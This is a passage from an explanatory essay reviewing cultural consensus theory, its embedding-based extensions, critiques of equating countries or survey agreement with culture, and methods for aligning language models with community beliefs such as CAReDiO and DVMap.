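The largest improvements were for whether a face has long hair (.26 to .55), looks White (.38 to .60) or looks Asian (.19 to .39). People are unlikely to hold rival shared beliefs about which faces have long hair, so some of the improvement probably comes from other differences between raters.

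The food data give another reason for caution. In the companion paper, which uses the same ratings from lay people, a model with several groups scored .48 and a model with a single consensus scored .32. In the main paper, the scores are .56 and .52. The companion paper's model treats all foods as equally hard to rate and assumes that people's shift biases are small. The main paper's model drops both restrictions, which probably explains why a single consensus predicts the ratings much better there and leaves less for extra groups to explain. This isn't certain, because the two analyses may also have held out different foods.

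### What the embeddings can and cannot supply

To check that the embeddings mattered, Gürkan and Suchow shuffled the embedding values among the public figures in the leadership data. A politician's list of numbers might contain values that had belonged to an athlete or an actor. The overall spread of values stayed the same, but R² fell to 0. The predictions therefore depended on what the embeddings captured about each person.

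Accuracy on the faces was highest for visible traits such as gender (.67), skin colour (.66) and hair colour (.64), and lowest for whether someone looks gay (.09), Hispanic (.17) or liberal (.20). All of these are impressions of computer-generated faces, so even an accurate prediction describes only the raters' stereotypes.

A model can score low because the raters disagreed, or because they agreed about something the embedding fails to capture. To try to separate the two for their own model, Peterson and colleagues repeatedly split each face's raters into random halves and measured how closely the halves' averages matched, which gives a rough ceiling for any model of the average. Their model came close to the ceiling for whether a face looks familiar or "looks like you", so disagreement explains most of the difficulty in predicting those judgements. It fell well short for whether a face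 looks Black. Peterson and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the image generator produced too few Black faces, although they could not rule out a weakness in the embeddings.

A moderator could have the same problem with a forum's slang. The members might all agree on what a phrase means, but if the phrase was rare in the network's training text, its embedding may not reflect that meaning. Gürkan and Suchow's word embeddings came from word2vec, a method published in 2013, and newer embeddings may do better.

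The model also needs enough rated items to learn the weights. Gürkan and Suchow tested this on the leadership data by training on between 10% and 80% of the 293 public figures. The model reached its full accuracy with 65%. With 10%, or about 29 figures, R² was .17, roughly half of what it achieved with 80%, so a developer who could collect ratings for only a few dozen comments would still get some use from the model. However, the test kept all 210 raters, so it did not measure accuracy with few raters, as in a small forum where only ten members answer the survey.

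The amount of data needed also seems to depend on the subject. Peterson and colleagues found that predictions for nearly every trait were still improving as the number of faces approached 1,000. Predictions also improved as the number of raters per face increased to 30.

### Rankings with known answers

Gürkan and Bai (2025) later applied the same idea to rankings in *Neural Thurstone Model*, which extends a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Thurstone's model gives each item a position on a line, such as from slow to fast. It assumes that people form a noisy impression of each position, with smaller errors if they know more, and rank the items by those impressions. Like classic CCT, it cannot place an item that nobody has ranked. The new version calculates the positions from embeddings, which it first passes through a small trainable layer so that it can learn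 relationships a weighted sum would miss.

Gürkan and Bai used tasks with correct answers: ordering US states from west to east, materials by hardness and animals by speed. They left out one item at a time, predicted its place, and compared the results with the true order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order.

| Task | New model, item left out | Original model, item included |
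|---|---|---|
| States, west to east | .72 | .68 |
| Animals by speed | .54 | .73 |
| Materials by hardness | .12 | .38 |

The original model had an advantage because it could use people's rankings of every item, including the one the new model had to predict. The new model still did slightly better on the states, but on hardness it was barely better than chance.

Another test used ten states that were not in the data. The model put 31 of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, while guessing would get about half. It got 33 right when it used embeddings of reasons GPT-4 had generated for thinking of a state as eastern or western.

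These tasks measure accuracy rather than agreement with a group. A model could do well on the states because its embeddings reflect real geography, even if the people in the study pictured that geography differently. The results are therefore weak evidence about shared beliefs, though they fit the pattern in the face data, where accuracy depended heavily on whether the embeddings contained the relevant information.

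### New items and new communities

The 40 tests used new items but the same raters. Peterson and colleagues recruited 4,157 people for the face ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most were from the United States, and 71% described themselves as White. In each session, a person rated 100 randomly chosen faces on one trait. With an 80–20 split, the model would typically have learned from about 80 of a person's ratings before it predicted the other 20.

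The food ratings came from 149 people on Prolific, a similar site, and 19 registered dietitians. Gandhi and colleagues excluded 15 of the 149 because their ratings correlated too weakly with the average. Gürkan and Suchow used all 149, which is the better choice for a model meant to find minorities with their own beliefs. The joke ratings came from a dataset of internet users' ratings that researchers commonly use to test recommendation systems.

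The experiments show that the model can predict people's ratings of items moderately well if they have already rated similar ones. Gürkan and Suchow did not test whether a model fitted to one community could predict the answers of another. They could easily have done this with the food data, by learning weights from the lay people and testing them on the dietitians, but they fitted the two groups separately.

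Tests of the simpler regression models have gone a little further. Gandhi and colleagues used the weights from their first sample to predict how 97 new people would rate 60 new foods, and they report high accuracy. Peterson and colleagues altered 50 computer-generated faces and 50 photographs of real people to look, for example, more or less trustworthy according to their model. About 1,000 new people then rated the results. The ratings moved in the intended direction for all ten traits, except for how familiar the real faces looked. Both studies show that the weights can carry over to new people. But Peterson and colleagues' new raters were again mostly White users of Mechanical Turk, and neither study chose people who were likely to judge the foods or faces differently.

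iDLC-CCT needs some answers from a new person before it can tell which group they belong to. Until then, it has only the size of each group to go on. Demographic information is unlikely to be a good substitute, because in the leadership data the groups did not line up clearly with the raters' demographic characteristics. Once a newcomer has rated enough items to be placed, the model can apply everything it has learned about that group.

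A new forum poses the same problem on a larger scale. If its members fit a group that the model already has, a few ratings could be enough to show this. If they don't, the model has no weights for them and must learn a new set from their ratings. A site with 100,000 communities would have to collect at least some ratings from each one.

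## Where one community ends, and whether culture is agreement

To predict what a community would say, a developer first has to decide whose answers count. This is fairly easy for r/santamonica, because its members chose to join. It is harder for "people in India", and much of the research on AI and culture concerns such groups. Researchers usually draw the boundary by country or language, by the groups people say they belong to, or by sorting people by their answers.

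### Countries and languages

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers on culture in language models, found that 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. These proxies are practical because national surveys are easy to obtain and most text is in an identifiable language. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can represent its dominant culture, but also gives reasons to doubt this. People tend to pay more attention to French writing from France than from Senegal, and some Egyptians give their opinions online in English.

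A country can stand in for a culture only if its residents have similar values that differ from those of people elsewhere. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) tested this with 558 studies based on the work of Geert Hofstede, whose surveys scored countries on values such as individualism. About 80% of the variation in values was within countries. The share between countries ranged from 16.6% for individualism to 20.8% for "power distance", how far people accept inequality in power.

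Each data point in that analysis was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Individuals vary more than averages do, so country should explain even less of the variation in individuals' answers. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained between 1% and 7% of the variation in responses, and Hofstede put the figure at 4.2%.

To see what these shares would mean for two people, suppose that values follow a bell curve within each country, and that one country's average is a standard deviation above the mean of all the national averages while another's is a standard deviation below it. If differences between countries accounted for 20% of the variation between individuals, a random resident of the first country would score higher than a random resident of the second 76% of the time. If the share were 4.2%, this would happen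 62% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

The 4.2% probably understates the importance of country, because careless or inconsistent answers count as variation within countries. But more careful surveys also find a lot of overlap. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three datasets with different measures of values, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values seemed good candidates for a system of meaning that a country's residents share and others do not. So a developer who finds that Indians largely agree on the importance of autonomy may not have found anything specific to India.

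These proportions may also change. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, communications technology and formal schooling have made countries more alike while increasing the differences within them. She thinks Fischer and Schwartz would probably not have obtained their result decades earlier.

There is also good evidence that countries matter. Van Pinxteren describes a test in which Michael Minkov and Hofstede took survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries and used a computer to group similar regions. Of the 64 African regions, 58 were grouped with the other regions of their own country, a tendency we wouldn't expect if national culture were unimportant. This is compatible with the overlap between individuals. Individual differences mostly cancel out in a regional average, so two countries' averages can be reliably different even when many residents of one would fit comfortably into the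 other.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, to match groups that differ in only one demographic fact, such as country or gender, and measures how far apart their answers are. Its figures imply that answers differed more between countries than between genders in about 92% of comparisons, and more than between education levels in about 82%. Country also made more difference than age or income. It is therefore a sensible choice for a researcher who can use only one demographic fact, although it may still be a weak guide to any particular person's values.

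The facts in that comparison did not include occupation. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may be more appropriate to talk about cultures of professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies than about cultures of countries.

*Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* proposes that regions within a country are also meaningful cultural units if a dimension that separates countries, such as individualism versus collectivism, separates the regions in a similar way and has similar causes. Sixty Russian regions passed this test, based on data from 18,768 respondents. But if Russia and its regions are both meaningful units, a developer can't use the test to decide which of them an AI system should represent.

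Some confusion comes from figures that describe only national averages. Researchers often place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), these axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies. That figure excludes the variance between people in the same society, which is the larger part of the total.

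The phrase "the beliefs of country X" is reasonable for questions that most residents answer the same way, and researchers have to check each question for such agreement. For other questions, the phrase usually means the national average, which is useful for comparing countries but is not a belief that residents share.

### Groups that people choose

People can also say for themselves which groups they belong to. Self-identification avoids some crude errors, such as using managers' passports to measure their cultural background, as one study quoted by Taras and colleagues did. It also gives some reason to hold members to the group's standards. Someone who joins r/RoastMe, for example, has at least accepted that others there will be rude.

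People who share a group label may still give different answers. The anthropologist Robert Aunger studied which foods people avoid in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (1999), he reports that dividing people in some other way sometimes produced groups with more agreement than dividing them by ethnicity.

Members of a community may be poor judges of what their group believes. Aunger cites the false-consensus effect, a well-established finding from social psychology that people overestimate how many others share their opinions. One reason is that they mostly know people like themselves. A regular on r/santamonica might correctly describe the views of twenty friends on the forum and wrongly attribute them to everyone else. It is safer for a developer to ask members for their own judgments and check whether they agree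 than to ask what the group believes.

### Groups found in the answers

iDLC-CCT needs no labels, but the groups it finds may not be real communities.

Gürkan and Suchow refitted the model to their leadership ratings several times, each time removing one way raters or items could differ. The number of groups changed a lot.

| What the model held fixed | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Scale bias | 1 |
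| Shift bias | 2 |
| Difficulty of the items | 8 |
| Competence | 10 |

The full model has six groups in this comparison but seven in the paper's main results, and some variation in the number of groups is to be expected. If the model cannot attribute differences between people's ratings to competence, it may attribute them to group membership, which would explain the rise to ten. The fall to one group when the scale bias is fixed is harder to explain. Gürkan and Suchow suggest that allowing for how people use the scale may help reveal differences between groups. But this bias had a standard deviation of only .08 across participants on a logarithmic scale, so a typical person stretched or squeezed their ratings by about 8%. An adjustment that small should not decide whether 210 raters form six groups or one. The version with one group also predicted new ratings nearly as well as the full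 model.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Gürkan and Suchow report an entropy for each version, which measures how evenly the raters are spread over the groups. Eight groups can have an entropy of at most 3 bits, but they report values of 3.5 and 4.0 for two versions with eight groups.

The number of groups would mean little even if it were stable, because a group of one person counts as much as a group of a hundred. The model found more than one group in all 40 of the paper's datasets. It found five in the ratings of hair colour and two in the ratings of how old faces look, though one of those two contained nearly everyone. Finding several groups is therefore weak evidence that the raters belong to different cultures.

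The groups are cultures only if their members learned their answers from one another. Gürkan and Suchow found no clear link between the leadership groups and demographics, and they take this as a sign that perceptions also come from knowledge and perspectives shared through social media and professional networks. They could be right, but they had no data on who had been in contact with whom, and the same result would appear if the groups were partly an artifact of the model.

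### Four American views of AI, or two

A later survey shows how hard it can be to interpret such groups. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) analysed the answers of 2,105 American adults to 62 questions, collected over three days in September 2021. The questions covered the harms and benefits people expected from AI, how responsible they considered various uses of it, and whom they trusted to set standards for it. Answers ranged from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive), and the analysis rescaled them to between 0 and 1. A version of CCT that infers the number of groups but does not use embeddings found four groups.

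The paper tabulates the most divisive item from each of five sets of questions:

| Item | Group of 1,217 | Group of 504 | Group of 218 | Group of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern: less personal interaction | .30 | .77 | .01 | .89 |
| Likely benefit: smarter technology | .11 | .55 | .03 | .93 |
| Responsible use: automating manufacturing jobs | .18 | .75 | .02 | .94 |
| Trust: colleges and universities | .35 | .82 | .02 | .97 |
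| AI's role in threats to democracy | .50 | .67 | .04 | .96 |

Gürkan and Suchow describe the 218 as consistently negative about AI and the 166 as consistently positive. Attitudes do tend to be consistent in this way, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous will probably also distrust the people who oversee it. The answers of the group of 504 would be hard to produce by habit alone, because its members worry about the harms of AI but believe that it is well regulated and trust the institutions that set its standards. The groups also share some views, since all except the 166 were strongly concerned about a lack of transparency in how AI makes decisions.

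The other possibility is that the two smallest groups are mostly people who choose the ends of the scale. For a group's answer to be .01 or .02, its members must choose the lowest option almost every time. The four groups also come in the same order on all five items. If they held rival sets of beliefs, one might expect the order to change on some items, for example because people who fear for jobs still trust universities. These five items exaggerate the extremes because they were chosen for showing the most disagreement, but the paper reports that the groups of 218 and 166 were consistently at the two ends across the survey.

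The model is supposed to correct for people who always mark low, but someone with a strong habit of marking low gives much the same answers as a member of a group whose shared answers are all low. Either explanation can fit the data, so the model's result depends partly on its starting assumptions.

The item on smarter technology is also odd. By the paper's coding, the largest group thinks it very unlikely that AI will lead to smarter technology (.11), which would be a strange belief for more than half of the public. The paper discusses this item as a "potentially detrimental outcome", although the survey listed it among the possible benefits. Perhaps some questions were coded in the opposite direction. If the codes followed the order of the options on the screen, scores near 0 throughout would mean that the 218 had repeatedly ticked the first option.

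Both explanations are probably true of some of the 384 people in the two extreme groups. Counting the people who gave the same response to nearly all 62 questions could help to separate the two explanations, and a second survey with the options in reverse order would help more. Gürkan and Suchow report neither check. They did check whether the groups differed by age, gender, location and other characteristics, and found little beyond a slight tendency for government employees, people earning over $100,000 and non-Christians to be more negative. This result doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a habit of choosing extreme answers might be unrelated to demographics too.

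The distinction would matter to an AI moderator. Some members of any forum would mark almost every joke as very offensive. If the moderator treated them as a community with its own norms, it would remove nearly all of the jokes on their behalf.

The model also places each person in exactly one group. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since people often move between cultures and follow different norms in different settings. The same person might enjoy insults on r/RoastMe and report them on r/santamonica. Asking about each forum separately would handle that case, but not the case of someone whose judgment of a single joke reflects both their religion and their profession. They leave overlapping membership to future models. The one extension they name, the Pitman–Yor process, would change the assumption about group sizes but would still put each person in only one group.

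### When the consensus depends on the sample

Aunger's objection goes beyond the difficulty of finding the right group, because he denies that culture consists of agreed answers. He quotes another anthropologist, Roy D'Andrade, on what he calls a minor scandal of the field, that culture is supposed to be shared but in actual groups "there is considerable disagreement concerning most items". Aunger asks how common a belief has to be before it counts as cultural. Any threshold, whether 51% or 90%, seems arbitrary, and every belief that is now common began with one person.

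He therefore defines culture by how people acquire it. A belief is cultural if someone learned it from others rather than from their own experience, however few people hold it. On this view, a joke that three members of r/santamonica taught one another is part of culture, but an opinion that all the members reached independently is not.

To test CCT, Aunger used interviews about food avoidances with 450 people from the Ituri Forest's various ethnic groups. He repeatedly changed the data in ways he thought could easily happen in ordinary fieldwork, such as removing the youngest people, using a different selection of questions or coding the answers differently. Each time he reran the standard analysis, it identified a significantly different set of beliefs as the consensus. When he drew random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group, the consensus varied almost as much as it did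 between ethnic groups. He could also fairly easily construct a sample that failed the test for consensus, although the other analyses indicated that these people did have a consensus about food.

People's competence scores also depended on whom Aunger grouped them with. In some earlier studies, high scorers were more intelligent or better educated than others, or were recognised experts. In the Ituri data they were none of these, nor were they especially central in their social networks.

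This is a serious warning, but it is hard to say how serious. The article only summarises the Ituri analyses and gives no sample sizes for them, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation is chance error from small samples. Aunger also admits that he broke several unwritten rules of the method, such as by recoding data as missing. A defender of CCT could reply that any statistical method gives different results if the analyst keeps changing the data. Aunger answers that researchers have to make such choices anyway, and that CCT gives them no way to tell which version is right.

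He also argues from published studies that culture and agreement can each occur without the other. Beliefs about "hot" and "cold" foods derive from the ancient Greek theory of bodily humours, so people almost certainly learned them from one another. But studies of these beliefs often find too little agreement to pass the test. When James Boster and Susan Weller asked Americans to classify foods as hot or cold, however, the Americans agreed with one another as much as members of a group that has such a system, apparently because they drew on what they knew about spiciness and serving temperature. Anyone unfamiliar with American life might have concluded from this agreement that Americans believe in humours.

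A failure to find agreement may mean there are two sets of answers, as Mueller and Veinott's reanalysis of the Guatemalan hot-cold data suggested, and newer versions of CCT can look for them. The American case is more troubling because the answers would not reveal the mistake. The Americans did share some knowledge, and had probably learned much of it from one another, but it wasn't the knowledge the questions were meant to measure. A developer could make the same mistake on a forum whose members agree that certain comments are unacceptable. The members might be applying a norm of their own, or recognising insults that almost any English speaker would recognise.

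Similar problems arise when researchers question a language model instead of people. An earlier study placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the map of national values alongside 107 countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests whether such positions are meaningful by separating the variation in answers due to chance, to the wording of the request, and to differences between models, which it treats as the cultural signal. It finds that the measurements substantially fail to locate a model's culture validly. Without this check, a researcher might attribute a result to a model's "culture" when asking the question in a different tone would change it.

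### What an answer leaves out

Another objection would remain even if the measurements were perfectly stable. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that an involuntary twitch, a deliberate wink and a parody of someone else's wink can all be the same movement of the eyelid. A "thin" description records only the movement, while a "thick" one also records what the person meant by it and how others would understand it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description central to his account of culture.

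His best-known example is the Balinese cockfight, which Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses in *Culture in the Code* to criticise current work on aligning AI. An outsider sees an illegal betting game in which two birds with metal spurs fight until one dies. Men sometimes stake a substantial part of their yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is clearly weaker. This looks irrational if the aim is to win money. Geertz explains the bets as mainly about allegiance and saving face. A record of who bet on which bird might support accurate predictions of future bets, but it would not contain this explanation.

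Ratings of comments have the same limitation. Suppose two members of r/santamonica both mark a comment as disrespectful, one because it contains a swear word and the other because it mocks somebody who has just lost their home. CCT counts their ratings as a match. But they will disagree about a friendly comment that contains the swear word, and about a politely worded one that mocks the same person. Ratings of many comments would partly expose the difference, and iDLC-CCT could learn from it if the embeddings captured the relevant features. The embeddings often would not capture them, because the text of a comment may not indicate what has just happened to the person it is about.

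Schmer-Galunder identifies three assumptions behind what she calls "thin alignment": that developers can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a system should try to maximise them. She challenges the first with Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. In many societies a person who receives a gift must give something in return, but only after a delay, because an immediate return would turn the gift into a purchase. A dataset of what people gave and received would miss this if it left out the timing. She challenges the last by arguing that the right amount of many values depends on the situation. Courage, for example, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible.

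The proposal to build CCT into AI systems relies on numerical answers to questionnaires, so the first two assumptions apply to it directly. Whether the third applies depends on what a developer does with the results. For example, a moderator that removes only the comments most members would want removed is not maximising respect.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, similarly criticise developers who collect ever more facts and survey answers about countries. They argue that this treats culture as the sum of its data points, and that nobody has said what a culturally appropriate output would look like. They set three conditions. The model must represent a limited and clearly specified cultural context. It must be able to produce "thick outputs", which reflect things such as formality, hierarchy and implied meaning. And each output must fit the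 context and intention that the user's request conveys.

They conclude that alignment with a culture is meaningful only for particular interactions, not as a general property of a model. A model could therefore answer 90% of questions about Singaporean values correctly and still address a Singaporean user inappropriately. They recommend that researchers, instead of relying on such scores, observe how people use a system and ask users from different backgrounds what they thought of its responses.

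This is plausible, but Orlowski and colleagues offer no experiment showing that it would produce better systems. In anthropological fieldwork, a researcher lives with a community for one to three years. Schmer-Galunder describes this as impractical for the purpose, and a site with 100,000 forums could not afford to commission it for each one. Schmer-Galunder also acknowledges that anthropology developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial governments and often imposed outsiders' categories on the communities it described. An expert's thick description can be wrong, and it may be harder to check than a table of ratings.

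Orlowski and colleagues' advice to work with narrow contexts suits CCT fairly well. The theory already requires questions on one topic, and a single forum's standard of respect is much more manageable than the culture of Singapore.

### What CCT claims

Supporters of CCT can answer much of this by claiming only that the method detects agreement where it exists, which does not require culture to consist of agreement. Aunger himself reports that its users see its main purpose as deciding when it is legitimate to summarise a group by its majority view. When Romney and colleagues found no single set of answers about hot and cold remedies, they said so and did not average the answers. By this standard, Aunger's examples of cultural beliefs without consensus are not failures of the method, because the people concerned disagree about something they learned from one another, and CCT correctly detects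 that disagreement.

The reply works less well against his other points. If leaving out the youngest people changes the consensus, then it matters a lot who was asked, whatever one thinks culture is. A developer can at least test for this by repeating the analysis on different subsets of members and using only the answers that stay the same. The case of the Americans who classified foods is harder to deal with, because their agreement was real but was not about what it seemed to be about. To discover that, a researcher has to already know something about the community or talk to its members.

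The reply also fits the original theory better than it fits iDLC-CCT. Classic CCT includes a test for consensus that a group can fail, but iDLC-CCT assigns everybody to some group and predicts answers for every group it finds. Very low competence scores, or many tiny groups, might warn a careful researcher that there is little or no consensus. But a finding of no consensus is not one of the model's outputs, and an automated moderator would keep using its predictions unless a developer had added a rule for when to stop.

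The reply to the objection from thick description is mostly a concession. An agreed answer to "Is this comment disrespectful?" may be all a moderator needs to handle ordinary comments. But it doesn't include the members' reasons, and people with different reasons can agree for a long time before an unusual comment divides them. A developer who wants those reasons will have to ask for them separately.

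## Training language models on shared beliefs

iDLC-CCT returns a number for each comment. A moderator that can read a whole discussion and explain a removal to the person who posted will almost certainly be a language model. A developer who knows what r/santamonica's members agree on therefore still has to get that knowledge into one. The available methods differ in where the belief ends up, which matters for the proposal because people can trace a decision to a belief, or correct the belief, only if they can find it.

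### Where the belief is kept

The easiest method is to name the community in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The prompt contains only the name, but what the model associates with that name is spread over billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can simply look it up. If the model's associations with r/santamonica are wrong, the members have no written statement of them to correct.

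In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried this with five countries. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 900 everyday dilemmas, and a second model scored its answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. They then compared the scores with each country's results in GLOBE, a survey of middle managers. Telling the model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of the reductions was statistically significant.

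A developer can also put the beliefs themselves in the prompt. Software stores survey answers, statements of norms or past decisions in a database and retrieves those relevant to the case, as in the earlier test that gave Jev-compact the rules supported by a forum's past decisions. Each belief is a line of text that members can read and a developer can change in minutes. But the model may use this text poorly. When Agarwal and colleagues listed a country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt, the results were inconsistent and often no better than with no information about the country, even though they judged the answers against the same scores. A larger model might do better, and a statement such as "members find jokes about people's jobs disrespectful" is easier to apply than a score for hierarchy.

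Fine-tuning encodes a belief in a model's parameters by continuing its training on examples of the community's answers. A developer can publish the examples for members to inspect, but they don't show what the model learned from them. Changing one belief requires more training, which may affect others. A prompt may not reliably undo the training. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, which examines models' internal activity, finds that values from training and values from a prompt only partly share a mechanism.

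The last option is to keep a separate component for each group. Modular Pluralism uses one language model per community and another model to combine their outputs. To reproduce the spread of opinion in the United States, for example, it can weight the components by the shares of Democrats and Republicans. An operator could replace r/santamonica's component without changing r/RoastMe's, although each component is as hard to interpret as any other trained model. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects to the system's strong and hard-to-test assumption that each community model represents its population well. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids training altogether. It picks the values that seem relevant to a request and steers the model's internal activity towards each of them while the model writes.

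Models trained on single values, called "experts", can also interfere with one another when developers merge them. Values are correlated in real data, so the experts resemble one another, and strengthening one can change the others. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses this with a method called DisAlign. It first extracts what the experts have in common, the "consensus", then splits the remainder into parts for particular values, which developers can adjust more independently. In tests on three datasets, DisAlign gave more accurate control than existing methods.

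"Consensus" here means structure that several trained models share, which doesn't require any group of people to agree. A developer could apply the same mathematics to experts trained on different forums. The common part might contain standards that r/RoastMe and r/santamonica share, but the developer would have to check that with the members.

### Choosing training data with CCT

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, draw on CCT to choose examples for fine-tuning. They want examples that are central to a culture and also set it apart from others. Ideally, they would pick the pairs of questions and answers with the highest value of

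p(pair in the target culture) − γ × (average p(pair in the other cultures)),

where γ sets how much distinctiveness counts. Nobody knows these probabilities, so a language model estimates them by playing a panel of people. The panel has 15 ordinary members of the culture, with demographic details from the World Values Survey, three or five cultural experts (the paper gives both numbers) and three cross-cultural researchers. Each role-player scores an answer by

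Δ = log p(culture | question, answer) − log p(culture | question),

which measures how much the answer raises the probability that the speaker belongs to the culture. The method averages Δ over the panel. It adds a second score, based on a classifier's estimate that the answer does not come from any of the other cultures, and a bonus for differing from examples already in the set.

The procedure then runs as follows:

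1. The model writes 100 questions on each of many topics, such as family obligations.
2. It answers each question in several roles, after seeing answers from other cultures and an instruction to emphasise what is distinctive.
3. The method scores the answers and keeps the best one.
4. The model rewrites the question to draw out more of the points that scored well and fewer of those that scored badly.
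5. After several rounds, the developer ranks the pairs, removes near-duplicates and fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 pairs per culture.

CAReDiO borrows less from CCT than it may seem to. It counts every role-player equally instead of weighting them by competence, and it doesn't test whether the panel shares one set of answers. Rewriting the questions also changes what the agreement means. Romney and colleagues could discover that people disagreed about hot and cold remedies, but a procedure that keeps revising a question until the answers score well is unlikely to reveal such disagreement.

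The formula also scores a belief by how distinctive it is of a culture, not by how many people hold it. By Bayes' rule, Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between how common an answer is in the culture and how common it is in general. If 90% of people in China and 90% of people everywhere would give an answer, it scores log 1, or zero. An answer that 20% of people in China and 5% of people everywhere would give scores log 4, about 1.39. The minority view scores higher because it is better evidence of where the speaker comes from. In practice the bias may be weaker, since the scoring prompt asks role-players to rate from 1 to 5 how representative an answer is.

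Yao and colleagues tested the method on 15 cultures. Their average score combines results from two versions of a cultural knowledge quiz, two opinion surveys, and open-ended questions from Prism, a collection of real conversations between people and AI models. An AI judge rated the answers to the open-ended questions.

| Model | Average, no country named | Average, country named | Average, after CAReDiO | World Values Survey, country named | World Values Survey, after CAReDiO |
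|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.2 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 69.9 | 69.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from telling the model to act as a chatbot that knows the country's culture well, which requires no training. Training with CAReDiO then adds between 1.0 and 3.1 points to the average. It adds almost nothing on the World Values Survey test, which compares the model's answers with people's actual answers. On the other survey, the two larger models matched a country's most common answer about three percentage points more often after training. Without this training, GPT-5 averaged 74.1 when the prompt named the country, more than any of the three trained models.

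A further test separated the two halves of the method. When examples were chosen by the panel's score alone, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose slightly, but the model matched the most common human answer on only 54.9% of survey questions, compared with 55.8% for simply naming the country and 56.2% for the full method. This test therefore gives little evidence that the CCT-inspired part alone brings a model closer to people's survey answers.

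### When the members are simulated

The central difficulty is that the same model may play every role. If it gives the same answer under twenty descriptions, the agreement reflects what the model has learned from text by and about a culture. That may be quite accurate, but the answers are not a sample of the culture's members.

Yao and colleagues reply that they need only a varied panel with enough cultural competence to identify what people share, not accurate simulations of individuals. To support this, they had GPT-5 play seven roles for each culture and compared the results with human survey answers. A single role matched the most common human answer 58.6% of the time, and the panel's consensus matched it 59.9% of the time, an improvement of 1.3 percentage points.

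The same test gives a reason to distrust the agreement between roles. Two roles agreed with each other about 80% of the time on average. Under the classic CCT model, two equally competent people who match on 80% of questions with four options should each be right about 89% of the time. The role-players were right about 59% of the time. The calculation is rough because the survey questions don't all have four options, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The roles seem to share many of their errors, which violates CCT's assumption that people answer independently. Some of the questions probably divide real people too, so they may have no shared answer, but then a faithful panel would also be divided.

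One of the examples of successful training illustrates the risk. When a model trained for the United Kingdom was asked for advice about becoming more honest, its answer described 'the concept of "keeping it British"' as balancing honesty with politeness. Few British people would recognise this as a concept. If the model playing the panel makes the same mistake, the panel is unlikely to reject the answer.

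In the study, three native annotators in each of the United States, China, Japan and Poland also rated answers to 100 questions, and they tended to prefer CAReDiO's answers to those of other methods. They could have caught an invented custom. However, their scale, which is supposed to measure consensus, gives only 2 out of 5 to a culturally neutral answer that people could use anywhere, so an answer that a whole country agreed on would score low if the rest of the world agreed too. The annotators' preference is therefore evidence that the answers seemed recognisably Chinese or Polish, and weaker evidence that most people in China or Poland would give them.

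Some of the same researchers later collected data that can be used to check such simulations. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build a dataset called Re3Culture. Participants reported their own values and, separately, what they thought their community valued. A model's answers were closer to the participants' when it was asked to play members of a culture than when it was given no role, but a random subset of real participants represented the whole sample considerably better. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones and resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. In Singapore, they resembled the three largest ethnic groups more than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

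In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants themselves valued. This makes sense if models learn mostly from what people write about a culture. The gap is a problem when role-play is used to find a consensus, because a simulated panel could reproduce a norm that members of r/santamonica all attribute to one another but few hold.

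### Training on real people's answers

Developers can avoid this problem by starting from survey answers. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries are too varied to be useful units and looks for agreement in much smaller groups. It describes each World Values Survey respondent by 11 characteristics, including country, age, religion, income and occupation. If several people have the same profile, the method keeps their answer to a question only if all of them gave it. For example, if two of three people with the same profile say that work is very important and the third disagrees, the method discards their answers to that question.

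This standard is strict but rarely applies, because only 32.8% of the samples share a profile with another. For the rest, the "consensus" is one respondent's answer, so there is no disagreement to filter out. Zhu and colleagues report that the filter removed about 9.2% of samples. If that is a share of the whole dataset, roughly three-quarters of the remaining samples rest on one person's answer.

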